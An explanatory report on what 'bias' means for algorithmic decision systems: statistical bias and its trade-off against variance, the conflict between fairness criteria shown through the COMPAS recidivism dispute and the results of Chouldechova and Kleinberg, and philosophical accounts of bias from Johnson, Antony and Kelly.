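# What "moral bias" in an algorithm means, and whether removing it presupposes a correct morality

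## What does it mean to call an algorithm biased?

People use the term "algorithmic bias" for several different faults in computer systems that make decisions or help people make them. Banks use such systems to judge who will repay a loan, hospitals to support diagnoses, and child-protection agencies to choose which families a social worker should visit. A critic who calls one of these systems biased may mean that its estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, that it treats one group of people unfairly, or that it embodies a moral judgement that morality does not support. One of these complaints can be correct while the others are mistaken, so assessing a charge of bias requires knowing which complaint the critic is making and what would show it to be correct.

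The word "algorithm" is ambiguous. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, observes that some people use it to mean a piece of mathematics, which it would be silly to call racist, while others mean a whole automated decision system at work in an institution. Most disputes concern something between the two. Developers run a learning procedure over records of past cases to obtain a model that makes predictions about new ones. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, point out that people who speak of a biased algorithm nearly always mean this model.

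### Deviation from a standard

In everyday English, "bias" is an accusation, but *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses the word in an older, more neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. This definition doesn't imply that a bias is bad. The kind of bias depends on the standard. An estimate that deviates from the true value in a population has a statistical bias, and a judgement that deviates from a moral norm has a moral bias. There can also be legal, social and psychological biases.

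Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that it would count any crime as a bias, since crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and also the performance of an athlete who failed a tryout that only 2 percent of candidates passed. Fazelpour and Danks require the deviation to be systematic, which excludes an isolated crime but presumably not a career burglar's repeated crimes. Waters and Honenberger prefer to say that a bias breaks a symmetry that matters in the context, such as the even odds of a fair coin. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024), a survey of philosophical theories, explains that philosophers also disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. In this report, "bias" in the neutral sense means systematic deviation from some standard, and a standard is whatever an estimate, judgement or decision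 has to meet.

In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the word "bias" more narrowly, for computer systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. They set aside the value-neutral sense that statisticians use. Their definition excludes systematic errors that lead to no unfair outcome and unfair outcomes that occur only by accident. On their account, a system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

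Stinson describes two cases that the two definitions classify differently. For the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and hired teachers too slowly, which left the classes at the end of the alphabet without teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. Stinson also once supervised a university examination in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames in Z were Asian. The hall had the same lighting and desks as the others, and nobody was disadvantaged by sitting there. On Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, the school boards' arrangement was biased but the examination hall was not. On the neutral definition, both were biased because both departed from the ethnic make-up of the student body.

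The choice between these usages is partly verbal, but it affects when the moral judgment is made. Anyone who calls a system biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense is already judging it morally and must defend the word "unfairly". On the neutral usage, that judgment is a further claim. Danks and London therefore consider a bare accusation of bias uninformative, because it leaves out the standard, the size and source of the deviation, and whether the deviation is ultimately objectionable.

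*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives both a statistical and a legal definition of bias. In the statistical sense, bias distorts a result systematically, whereas random error balances out on average. In American courts, impermissible bias means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others.

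### One thing, two standards

Because bias is relative to a standard, the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London illustrate this with the gender make-up of professions. When they wrote, women made up 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions have a large statistical bias relative to the general population. Deciding whether either has a moral bias requires a well-defined moral standard and facts beyond these percentages. There is some reason to treat the first figure as a symptom of discrimination, since women have a history of suffering it at work and men do not, but something may also be unjustly keeping men out of speech pathology.

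In another of their examples, the statistical and moral standards conflict. Suppose a health service trains a model to help allocate care. The model's predictions will affect who gets treatment and so shape the future population. If it learns from records that reflect present injustice, it may help perpetuate that injustice. Its developers might therefore train it on data that reflect the distribution they think ought to hold. Such a model deliberately deviates from the statistical facts to meet a moral standard. Anyone who proposed to remove "the bias" from it would first have to say which bias they meant. The example assumes that the developers are right about what a just distribution looks like. Danks and London don't need to defend that assumption, since their point is conceptual, but a real health service would.

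They also sort biases by where the bias enters a system. The most familiar source is the training data. A self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs, which is a bias if the maker means to sell it across the United States but not if the car never leaves the city. Bias can also come from the choice of information. The law may forbid the use of a variable that improves prediction, and the developer must then deviate from either the legal standard or the statistical one.

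Sometimes the bias comes from the processing itself, often by design. Statisticians may choose an estimator that is slightly off on average because its results vary less between small samples. Danks and London also describe an autonomous weapon with an added module that stops it firing near a UNESCO-protected site, so that, for a moral reason, its decisions differ from a neutral algorithm's. Other biases arise only in use. The American car may go to Britain, where people drive on the left. Or users may misread an output, taking a "surveillance value" for the probability that a person is doing or planning something wrong when it measures only how uncertain that person's identity is.

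For most of these examples, one can imagine people agreeing on the standard, but this is harder for an example from Danks and London. When a self-driving car must distribute a risk of death, some people think it should minimise casualties wherever they fall, and others think it may give extra weight to its own passengers. A car that favours its passengers is morally biased on the first view and unbiased on the second, and whichever design the maker picks, someone will call the car biased. If favouring passengers turned out to be the only way to make people trust such cars, and the cars saved many lives, there might be a moral case for building the bias in.

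### A system that ranks patients for an organ

An invented case helps keep the three complaints apart. A hospital network has fewer livers than patients who need one. It uses a system that estimates each patient's chance of living at least five years after a transplant, combines the estimate with other considerations into a priority score, and refuses a place on the waiting list to anyone who scores below a cut-off.

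Suppose that the survival estimates run low. Statisticians define the bias of an estimate as the difference between its average value and the true value of the quantity:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E stands for the average over many repetitions. If the system gives patients of a certain kind an average 70 percent chance of living five years, and 80 percent of them would do so, the bias is 70 − 80 = −10 percentage points. This is statistical bias, and calculating it requires no moral premise. If every patient's estimate is ten points too low and patients are ranked by estimated survival alone, the bias does not change their order, although a fixed cut-off will exclude more people.

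Suppose instead that, among patients who would have lived five years with a new liver, the system turns away 20 percent of those in one ethnic group and 10 percent of those in another. The complaint is now group unfairness, meaning that the system treats or affects groups differently in a way that violates a stated fairness criterion. Here the criterion is that equally good candidates should face an equal risk of being wrongly refused. There are competing criteria, and someone has to choose among them.

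Or suppose that the estimates are accurate and the error rates equal, but the priority score includes a few points for social standing, so that a company director goes ahead of a cleaner with the same prognosis. This is moral bias because the system's judgements about who should come first deviate systematically from the moral norm that social standing gives nobody a stronger claim to a liver. Most people will accept that norm, but the accusation of bias still depends on it, and better survival data would neither support nor rebut the accusation.

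The case is plausible. The University of Alabama at Birmingham used organ allocation as its example when it described a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. The researchers argue that current tests don't prove AI models are morally competent, and that evidence of moral competence is key to deploying them safely.

### Predictions, moral judgements and artificial moral agents

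The organ system both predicts and ranks. When it outputs a 70 percent chance of survival, it makes a prediction that can be checked against what later happens to patients. When it puts one patient ahead of another, it in effect makes a judgement about who ought to have the liver, and later events cannot confirm that judgement in the same way. In real systems, predictions and value judgements are often hard to separate. A university that wants to predict "student success", the running example in Fazelpour and Danks, must first decide whether success means grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students. Members of the university will weigh these differently, so deciding what the model should predict already involves a value judgement.

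An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to make moral judgements or act on them. Some authors define the term more narrowly. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) use it for robots capable of moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, require that a machine perceive its surroundings, make ethical judgements on its own, and act on them in novel situations without a human controlling it.

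Formosa and Ryan mark the boundary with four levels taken from the philosopher James Moor. A kettle that can burn your hand has ethically significant effects but is hardly an agent. A cash machine that dispenses the right amount behaves as an honest teller would, but nothing in it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent does represent ethical considerations and applies them to new cases. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer, because its program equates the right action with the one that maximises happiness. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. They reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for explicit and full agents, so a system that only calculates survival does not qualify. A system that weighs urgency against waiting time as competing moral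 claims does, though only within one narrow domain.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are hard to fit into this scheme because they learn patterns from large amounts of text, and nobody can point to the rule behind a given answer. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that they have no moral agency and asks only whether their behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. The first of Brophy's ten criteria is "moral concordance", meaning agreement with widely accepted moral principles and social norms. This is also a standard, and a debatable one, because a model could meet it fully even if its society's accepted principles were wrong.

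*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a more demanding idea from recent work, that a model should give morally acceptable answers (moral performance) and give them for morally appropriate reasons (moral competence). A model without such reasons might still give verdicts that don't deviate from any norm. Moral bias, as defined here, is therefore a fault of performance, and its absence would not show that a machine understands anything about morality.

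### Noise and single mistakes

Many errors are not biases. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, explains the difference with teams of five at a shooting range, where each team shares a rifle and each member fires once. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. This error is bias, and it suggests an explanation, such as a bent gunsight. Another team's shots scatter around the bull's-eye in no consistent direction, which is noise.

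Human institutions produce a great deal of it. In a study of American asylum cases that judges received at random, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. (Either judge may also be biased, in the sense of being consistently too harsh or too lenient. The noise belongs to the system that hands out cases between them.)

If the targets are turned round so that the bull's-eye is hidden, the scatter of the hits is still visible, but nobody can tell which of two tight clusters is nearer the bull's-eye. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that one can measure noise without knowing the right answer. When the same software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average, which shows noise however long the task really took. But the pattern of hits alone is not enough to measure bias. This matters for moral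 judgement, where people disagree about the right answer and some doubt that there is one.

A single mistake is not enough to establish either bias or noise. One wrongful refusal by the organ system might come from a consistent tendency, from scatter, or from a clerk's typing error. In The Conversation's interview *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman says that identifying noise requires looking at sets of judgements, but that bias, being a psychological process, can show itself in an individual judgement. If bias is systematic deviation, one judgement can reveal it only when something is known about the process behind that judgement. An engineer who finds that the scoring formula awards points for social standing has discovered a systematic tendency without looking at any patient's case.

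### The question about a correct morality

One reason people give for building artificial moral agents, according to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, is that such machines are better moral reasoners than humans. Part of the attraction is that a machine might lack human biases. The objection is that nobody can call a machine a better moral reasoner without a standard of moral correctness, and people dispute every such standard.

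That objection can mean different things. It may mean that without a correct morality, a complaint of moral bias could not be true, because a judgement would have nothing to deviate from. It may mean that the complaint could be true, but nobody could know it without first knowing what morality requires. Or it may mean that some people could know it but would have no way to get others to agree.

A claim of bias can be true without anyone knowing it, even where morality is not at issue. The organ system may underestimate the survival of patients it refuses, and the hospitals will never observe the error because those patients never receive a liver. Fazelpour and Danks note the same gap in university records, which contain no results for rejected applicants. Each complaint (the low estimates, the unequal refusals and the points for social standing) must therefore be examined separately to see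 whether a correct morality is needed for it to be true, for anyone to know that it is true, or for people with different moral views to agree on it.

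## How does statistical bias differ from unfairness between groups?

A statistician can establish statistical bias by comparing a method's average result with the true value. Unfairness between groups is a judgment about how a system treats people, and no calculation can settle which groups matter or which differences between them are objectionable. People easily confuse the two because they support both claims with figures about errors, and because "unbiased" sounds as if it means "fair".

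### When a biased estimate is the better one

Write T for an estimate and θ for the true value. The bias of T is then E[T] − θ. An unbiased estimate can still be far off every time, provided its errors in the two directions cancel out over many repetitions. Statisticians therefore also look at the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, which splits into two parts:

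E[(T − θ)²] = bias² + variance

Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. In small samples, accepting a little bias can greatly reduce variance. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* calls this the bias-variance trade-off.

Suppose a hospital is estimating the share of patients with a rare liver disease who live five years after a transplant. The true figure is 80 percent, but the hospital has treated only five such patients. The share of survivors among those five is an unbiased estimate, but its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 18 percentage points, since each death changes it by 20. A statistician might instead average that share with the 70 percent survival rate of transplant patients in general. The resulting estimate is 75 percent on average, so it has a bias of −5 points. But it varies half as much from sample to sample, and its typical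 error is about 10 points.

The hospital has good reason to prefer the biased figure. But the formula takes no account of who the patients are. If the disease mainly affects one ethnic group, the adjustment will on average put that group's scores below their true level, and a fixed cut-off may then exclude some patients who would otherwise have qualified. Those patients might have a complaint about fairness, even though the adjusted estimates are closer to the truth for their own group than the unbiased ones. The figure of −5 doesn't show whether that complaint is justified.

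### What the fairness criteria compare

Tests of group fairness usually compare a system's predictions with later events, separately for each group. Let Y = 1 if the predicted event happens to a person and Y = 0 if it doesn't, let S be the person's score, and let G be their group. The system flags anyone whose score is above a cut-off c. A vertical bar means "among people for whom", so P(Y = 1 | S > c) is the proportion of flagged people to whom the event happens.

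A score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score face the same chance of the event, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

A stricter version also requires this chance to equal the score, so that in each group the event happens to 70 percent of the people who score 0.7.

Positive predictive value applies the same idea to a yes-or-no flag. It is the proportion of flagged people to whom the event happens, and the criterion requires it to be equal across groups:

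PPV = P(Y = 1 | S > c)

Equal error rates concern two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the proportion of people flagged among those to whom the event does not happen. The false negative rate is the proportion missed among those to whom it does:

FPR = P(S > c | Y = 0)

FNR = P(S ≤ c | Y = 1)

The detection rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. False alarms worsen both the predictive value and the false positive rate, but the two measures divide by different totals. The predictive value is the share of high scores that turn out right, which is what a judge looking at a high score wants to know. A defendant who was never going to reoffend wants to know the false positive rate, which is the share of such people who get a high score anyway.

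### The COMPAS dispute

These two concerns came into conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, checked them against two years of criminal records, and counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

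| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica's journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high score predicted a new arrest about equally well in both groups. Other researchers found the scores well calibrated by race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both sides' findings on the same data.

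*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data set. The mistake raised the measured overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and also affected the predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. The two sides disagreed about which comparison amounts to bias.

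### Why the criteria conflict

A system with equal predictive values across groups sometimes must have unequal error rates. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and the event the system predicts happens to 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. In each group, the system flags 80 percent of the people who experience the event, and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
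|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Event does not happen | 500 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone in group A to whom the event will not happen is four times as likely to receive a flag as a similar person in group B. Nobody has set a harsher cut-off for group A or fed the system worse data about it. The false alarms are in proportion to the correct flags, which are more numerous in group A, and they fall on a smaller number of people. Chouldechova expresses the relation in one equation, where p is the base rate, meaning the proportion of the group to whom the event happens:

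FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have equal predictive values but different base rates, they cannot have the same value for both error rates unless the predictions are perfect.

Equalizing the false positive rates in this example moves the inequality elsewhere. The operator could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent while keeping the predictive value at 80 percent, but by the equation, group A's detection rate would then have to be 20 percent, compared with 80 percent in group B. Or the operator could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent, which would match group A's rate without making anyone in group A better off. With detection unchanged, group B would have 160 false alarms instead of 40, and only half of its flags would be correct.

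In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The equation splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6 and the higher detection rate for Black defendants another 1.4, while their slightly better predictive value reduces the ratio. Unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but its size also depended on the other two factors.

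Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They require scores to be strictly calibrated within each group. They also require that people to whom the event happens have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people to whom it doesn't. If the groups' base rates differ, scores can meet these requirements only by predicting perfectly. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people to whom the event happens and y the average score of the others, the same in both groups. Then px + (1 − p)y = p for each group. Since p differs between the groups, subtracting one equation from the other and simplifying gives x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0.

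All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that satisfying all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem applies however the scores are assigned, including by a panel of human experts, so replacing the algorithm with a judge wouldn't avoid the conflict.

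Better prediction can reduce miscalibration and score imbalance between groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) considers scores that predict a yes-or-no event and are calibrated for the population as a whole. It adds the miscalibration between groups to the imbalance in scores, with weights that depend on how many people in each group are affected. The total equals the mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the event is distributed between the groups. If that distribution stays fixed, halving the mean squared error halves the total. In the paper's experiments, many fairness adjustments mostly exchanged one violation for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. A small total does not prove fairness, however, because deviations in opposite directions cancel out.

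### When the recorded truth is skewed

All these criteria treat Y as given, but people have to decide what Y stands for and record it. Fazelpour and Danks note that a university predicting student success could measure it by first-year or second-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, admitting or funding applicants by predicted first-year grades may put them at a disadvantage, which using second-year grades would reduce. The effect also depends on what the model is used for. If the university uses the same model to decide who gets extra tutoring, a minority student with a low prediction may get help.

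*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines fairness adjustments to early warning systems that vendors control. It treats the definition of success as a contested normative assumption rather than neutral ground truth.

Even when everyone agrees on the target, the records of it may be wrong. Fazelpour and Danks call this label bias. If the university measures success partly through teachers' informal assessments, the model learns to predict those assessments, including any prejudice in them. Suppose 60 of 100 students in each of two groups master the material, but teachers record 60 successes in one group and only 45 in the other. A model that predicted every record correctly would pass the tests of calibration, predictive value and error rates, but it would still underestimate the second group's rate of mastery by 15 percentage points. Label bias can therefore make groups that perform equally well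 appear to differ, and later decisions based on the records may make the difference real.

The same doubt applies to COMPAS. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, following Northpointe's own guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that arrests depend on policing as well as on crime. Arrest records omit undetected crime. If police watch one group more closely, they miss less of its crime, so the records make its base rate look too high relative to the other group's. Every figure in the dispute, including the predictive values that Northpointe cited in its defence, uses arrests to measure reoffending. Some critics propose counting only arrests for violent crime, which they think policing distorts less.

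The two problems need different remedies. Whether a defendant committed another crime is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to discover, so better records would make the estimates more accurate. But people can't use records to decide whether "success" should mean good grades or a well-paid job.

### Are the criteria requirements of fairness?

When base rates differ between groups, the impossibility results make every imperfect predictor unfair only if each criterion is a requirement of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven proposed criteria and argues that ten of them are not. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and then checks which criteria it violates.

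Everyone in Hedden's example receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. Each room has an expected 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the positive predictive values are 75 and 60 percent.

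The predictor does not use room assignments, and no other method could be expected to do as well. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5. The only criterion it meets is calibration within groups, since a coin labelled 0.6 has a 0.6 chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that violating the other criteria neither constitutes nor entails unfairness, in the sense of treating individuals unfairly because of the group they belong to. Such a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. Hedden also allows that calibration may not be enough for fairness, and that a fair prediction can be used in an unfair decision.

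One reply is that defendants differ from coins. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) note that we can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to judge people by what similar people did. They hold that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that claim. Such predictions may therefore have to meet conditions that predictions about coins do not, such as equal error rates.

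Hedden partly anticipates this. He imagines predicting loan defaults or crimes from ordinary data and then assigning the people to rooms at random. Even if error rates differed between the rooms, the predictions would not wrong anyone because of their room. But this version assumes that each score equals the individual's real probability, which data about other people cannot guarantee. Viganò and colleagues are right that Hedden's example doesn't rule out a requirement of equal error rates for systems that rely on such data, though establishing that requirement takes a further moral argument.

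Race also differs from room membership because it has a history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable cost to predictions for others. Babic and Johnson King (2025) ask whether the people behind a system care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence that they don't. In the example of 1,000 people per group, that ratio is one to one in both groups. In ProPublica's data, it is about 1.5 to one for Black defendants and about 0.76 to one for white defendants. By this measure, COMPAS looks worse than the worked example. But base rates also affect the ratio, so Hellman (2020) regards such a difference as only suggestive of unfairness.

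Other critics attack calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. It is appealing because a calibrated score seems to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them. For any other predictor, one can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. The problem also arises with ordinary groups. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. A judge who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race could easily overestimate the risk posed by a Black woman with a high score. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that fairness doesn't require calibration, since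 people don't regard its absence in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias.

Smola and Smola (2026) argue in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a longer list of criteria would not help either. They represent the difference between two groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a direction for measuring it. A finite list covers only some directions, so two groups can satisfy every criterion on it and still differ in another direction, even when their base rates are equal. The theorem is sound, but Smola and Smola count any remaining difference as unfairness. Hedden's two rooms also differ in their data, and that does not seem to wrong anyone. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts the whole approach on the grounds that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people in the institution that uses it.

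### What remains to be chosen

A fairness criterion can follow from a stated moral view. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives several of the standard criteria from assumptions about who benefits from a decision and who has an equal claim to benefit. Equal error rates follow if people with the same actual outcome have equal claims and each combination of decision and outcome is worth the same to members of either group. Someone who thinks a week in jail harms a poor defendant more than a rich one, because the poor defendant would lose a job, rejects the last assumption and needs a different criterion.

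Setting the cut-off also requires judging how bad each mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. If a missed offender is k times as harmful as a false alarm, total harm is lowest when the system flags everyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + k). The cut-off is then 28 percent for the lowest estimate and about 6 percent for a ratio of 15. Researchers can measure part of this harm, such as hospital bills and lost wages, but not how much one person's liberty should count against another person's safety.

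The same kind of choice arises with the invented system that ranks patients for a liver. Suppose that five-year survival is more common in one ethnic group than in another, for undisputed medical reasons. The hospitals could ensure that patients who would survive five years have the same risk of refusal in both groups, and that accepted patients in both groups are equally likely to survive that long. If the predictions are imperfect, Chouldechova's equation then implies that patients who will not live five years are more likely to be accepted if they belong to the group with better survival. Each of these patients counts as a false positive, but a patient who gains four years from a new liver may not consider the transplant a mistake. Whether the unequal chance of gaining those years is unfair depends on what the transplants are meant to achieve.

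## Does calling something biased already assume a correct norm?

Philosophers have two main theories of bias, which differ over where the moral judgement comes in. Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson's functional account defines a bias as whatever settles a conclusion when the evidence leaves several open, and calling something a bias in this sense doesn't criticise it. Thomas Kelly's norm-theoretic account defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Danks and London similarly define bias as "deviation from a standard", but they accept any standard, whereas Kelly holds that the objectionable kind of bias departs from a norm that really applies. If Kelly is right, anyone who accuses a machine of moral bias has already assumed that some moral norm is correct.

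### Bias as a way of choosing between hypotheses

The functional account starts from the fact that any finite set of data is consistent with endlessly many hypotheses. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2 and 4 may expect 8 next, because each number doubles the one before, or 7, because the steps grow by one each time. The three numbers fit both rules, so whoever settles on 8 is relying on something besides the data. Johnson defines biases roughly as assumptions that are not themselves evidence but systematically reduce the possible conclusions to a manageable number.

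Her main illustration comes from vision. The eye receives a flat pattern of light from a scene that has depth, and many scenes could produce the same pattern. When people look at two shaded circles on a page, one lighter at the top and the other lighter at the bottom, they usually see the first as a bump and the second as a hollow. A hollow lit from below would produce the same pattern as a bump lit from above, and both circles are in fact flat. The visual system processes shading as though light came from above, which works well in sunlight but misleads us about the circles. The opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea animal whose light came from cracks in the sea floor, and the animal would presumably see a hollow where we see a bump. Vision scientists had to discover this assumption because people can't find it by introspection.

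In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) argues that people could not know much without such biases. Children learn a language by about the age of four from a sample of speech that fits many possible grammars, so they must already favor some grammars over others. Scientists prefer simpler hypotheses, although nothing guarantees that nature is simple. Even the expectation that the future will resemble the past is a bias in this sense, since past experience is evidence about the future only for someone who already has that expectation. The same is true of machines. As Johnson recounts, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning algorithm can't predict anything about cases outside its training data without an "inductive bias", an assumption that connects those cases to the ones in the data.

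Johnson applies the idea to prejudice by imagining Mary, a candidate for several graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T, who has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, rejects her. So does Ms. O, who sincerely believes in equality but feels that Mary is less suitable, for reasons she could not defend if questioned. MatGPT, a program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers, also rejects her. Most of the successful students were men, and the program scores applicants by their similarity to those students. Mr. T relies on an explicit belief, Ms. O on an unconscious association, and MatGPT only on a measure of similarity, yet in each case the information that Mary is a woman leads to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. On the functional account, they share a bias because they share this pattern of input and output.

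A fourth evaluator, Dr. R, is harder to classify. Dr. R looks only at standardised test scores and avoids any information about gender. Mary has done badly on the tests, so Dr. R rejects her too. Johnson suggests that this may still be gender bias, if women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation and that inequality explains why Dr. R's method tends to exclude them. To find out, one would have to study the society that produced the scores, because inspecting Dr. R's beliefs, or a program's code, would not reveal this.

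The account explains why very different systems can have the same bias, but not what is wrong with that bias. The assumptions about light and about women both fill a gap in the evidence. Johnson accepts that a neutral account needs a further theory to distinguish good biases from bad ones.

### Where the functional account gets its norm

Antony came to this problem through what she calls the "Bias Paradox". Feminist critics had attacked the ideal of impartial knowledge, arguing that everyone thinks from some particular position. But if nobody can or should be impartial, it is hard to explain what is wrong with male bias. Her solution is that good and bad biases may come from the same mental dispositions exercised in different environments.

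One such disposition is to assume that members of a group share a hidden nature. People accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only a tiny fraction of ticks do, apparently because they think of ticks as the kind of thing that carries it. This habit is often useful, but when people apply it to an unfamiliar religious or ethnic group, a few violent members can make the whole group seem dangerous.

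True beliefs can also be a problem. Antony thinks it is probably true that most women value family over career. But when someone uses this to explain why elite universities employ so few women scientists, it suggests that women are simply like that, and it draws attention away from the arrangements that force women, but not men, to choose. She thinks the generalisation is true only because injustice has shaped the facts it describes.

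The functional account needs a moral norm to explain why MatGPT's bias is bad. In the case of the shaded circles, the "wrong environment" can mean merely one in which the assumption leads to false conclusions. But MatGPT's predictions might be accurate, since a profession that treats women badly will produce fewer successful women. So to call its environment wrong, one has to call it unjust. Antony does, and concludes that society needs democracy and distributive justice to make it "safe for bias". People who disagree with her about justice will disagree about which biases are bad, even if they accept her account of how biases work.

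Her separate norm for inquiry is that investigators should not care how the investigation comes out. Tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking, because a bias towards what one wants to be true is not constrained by the facts as a useful cognitive bias is. This norm is less contentious than a theory of justice. Under it, a hospital is wrong to adjust its survival estimates to favour its donors, but the norm gives no grounds for objecting to a program that has no desires and has correctly learned an unjust pattern.

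### Bias as departure from a genuine norm

Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm. Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a criminal court, whose standard of correctness is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court can fail to meet that standard through faulty evidence or honest misjudgement without being biased. If it fails because the judge believes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, the departure is systematic and the judge is biased. The norms can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). Mary's evaluators break an epistemic norm if they ignore her excellent grades in mathematics, and a moral one if they reject her because they don't respect women.

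Kelly distinguishes two senses of "biased" to account for biases that are not faults. In the pejorative sense, calling a person or a belief biased is a criticism, and it requires a departure from a genuine norm. In the non-pejorative sense, a coin is biased if it systematically departs from the standard of a fair coin, but calling it biased is not a criticism. Kelly's account therefore makes bias bad only in the pejorative sense, although Johnson describes it as making every bias bad.

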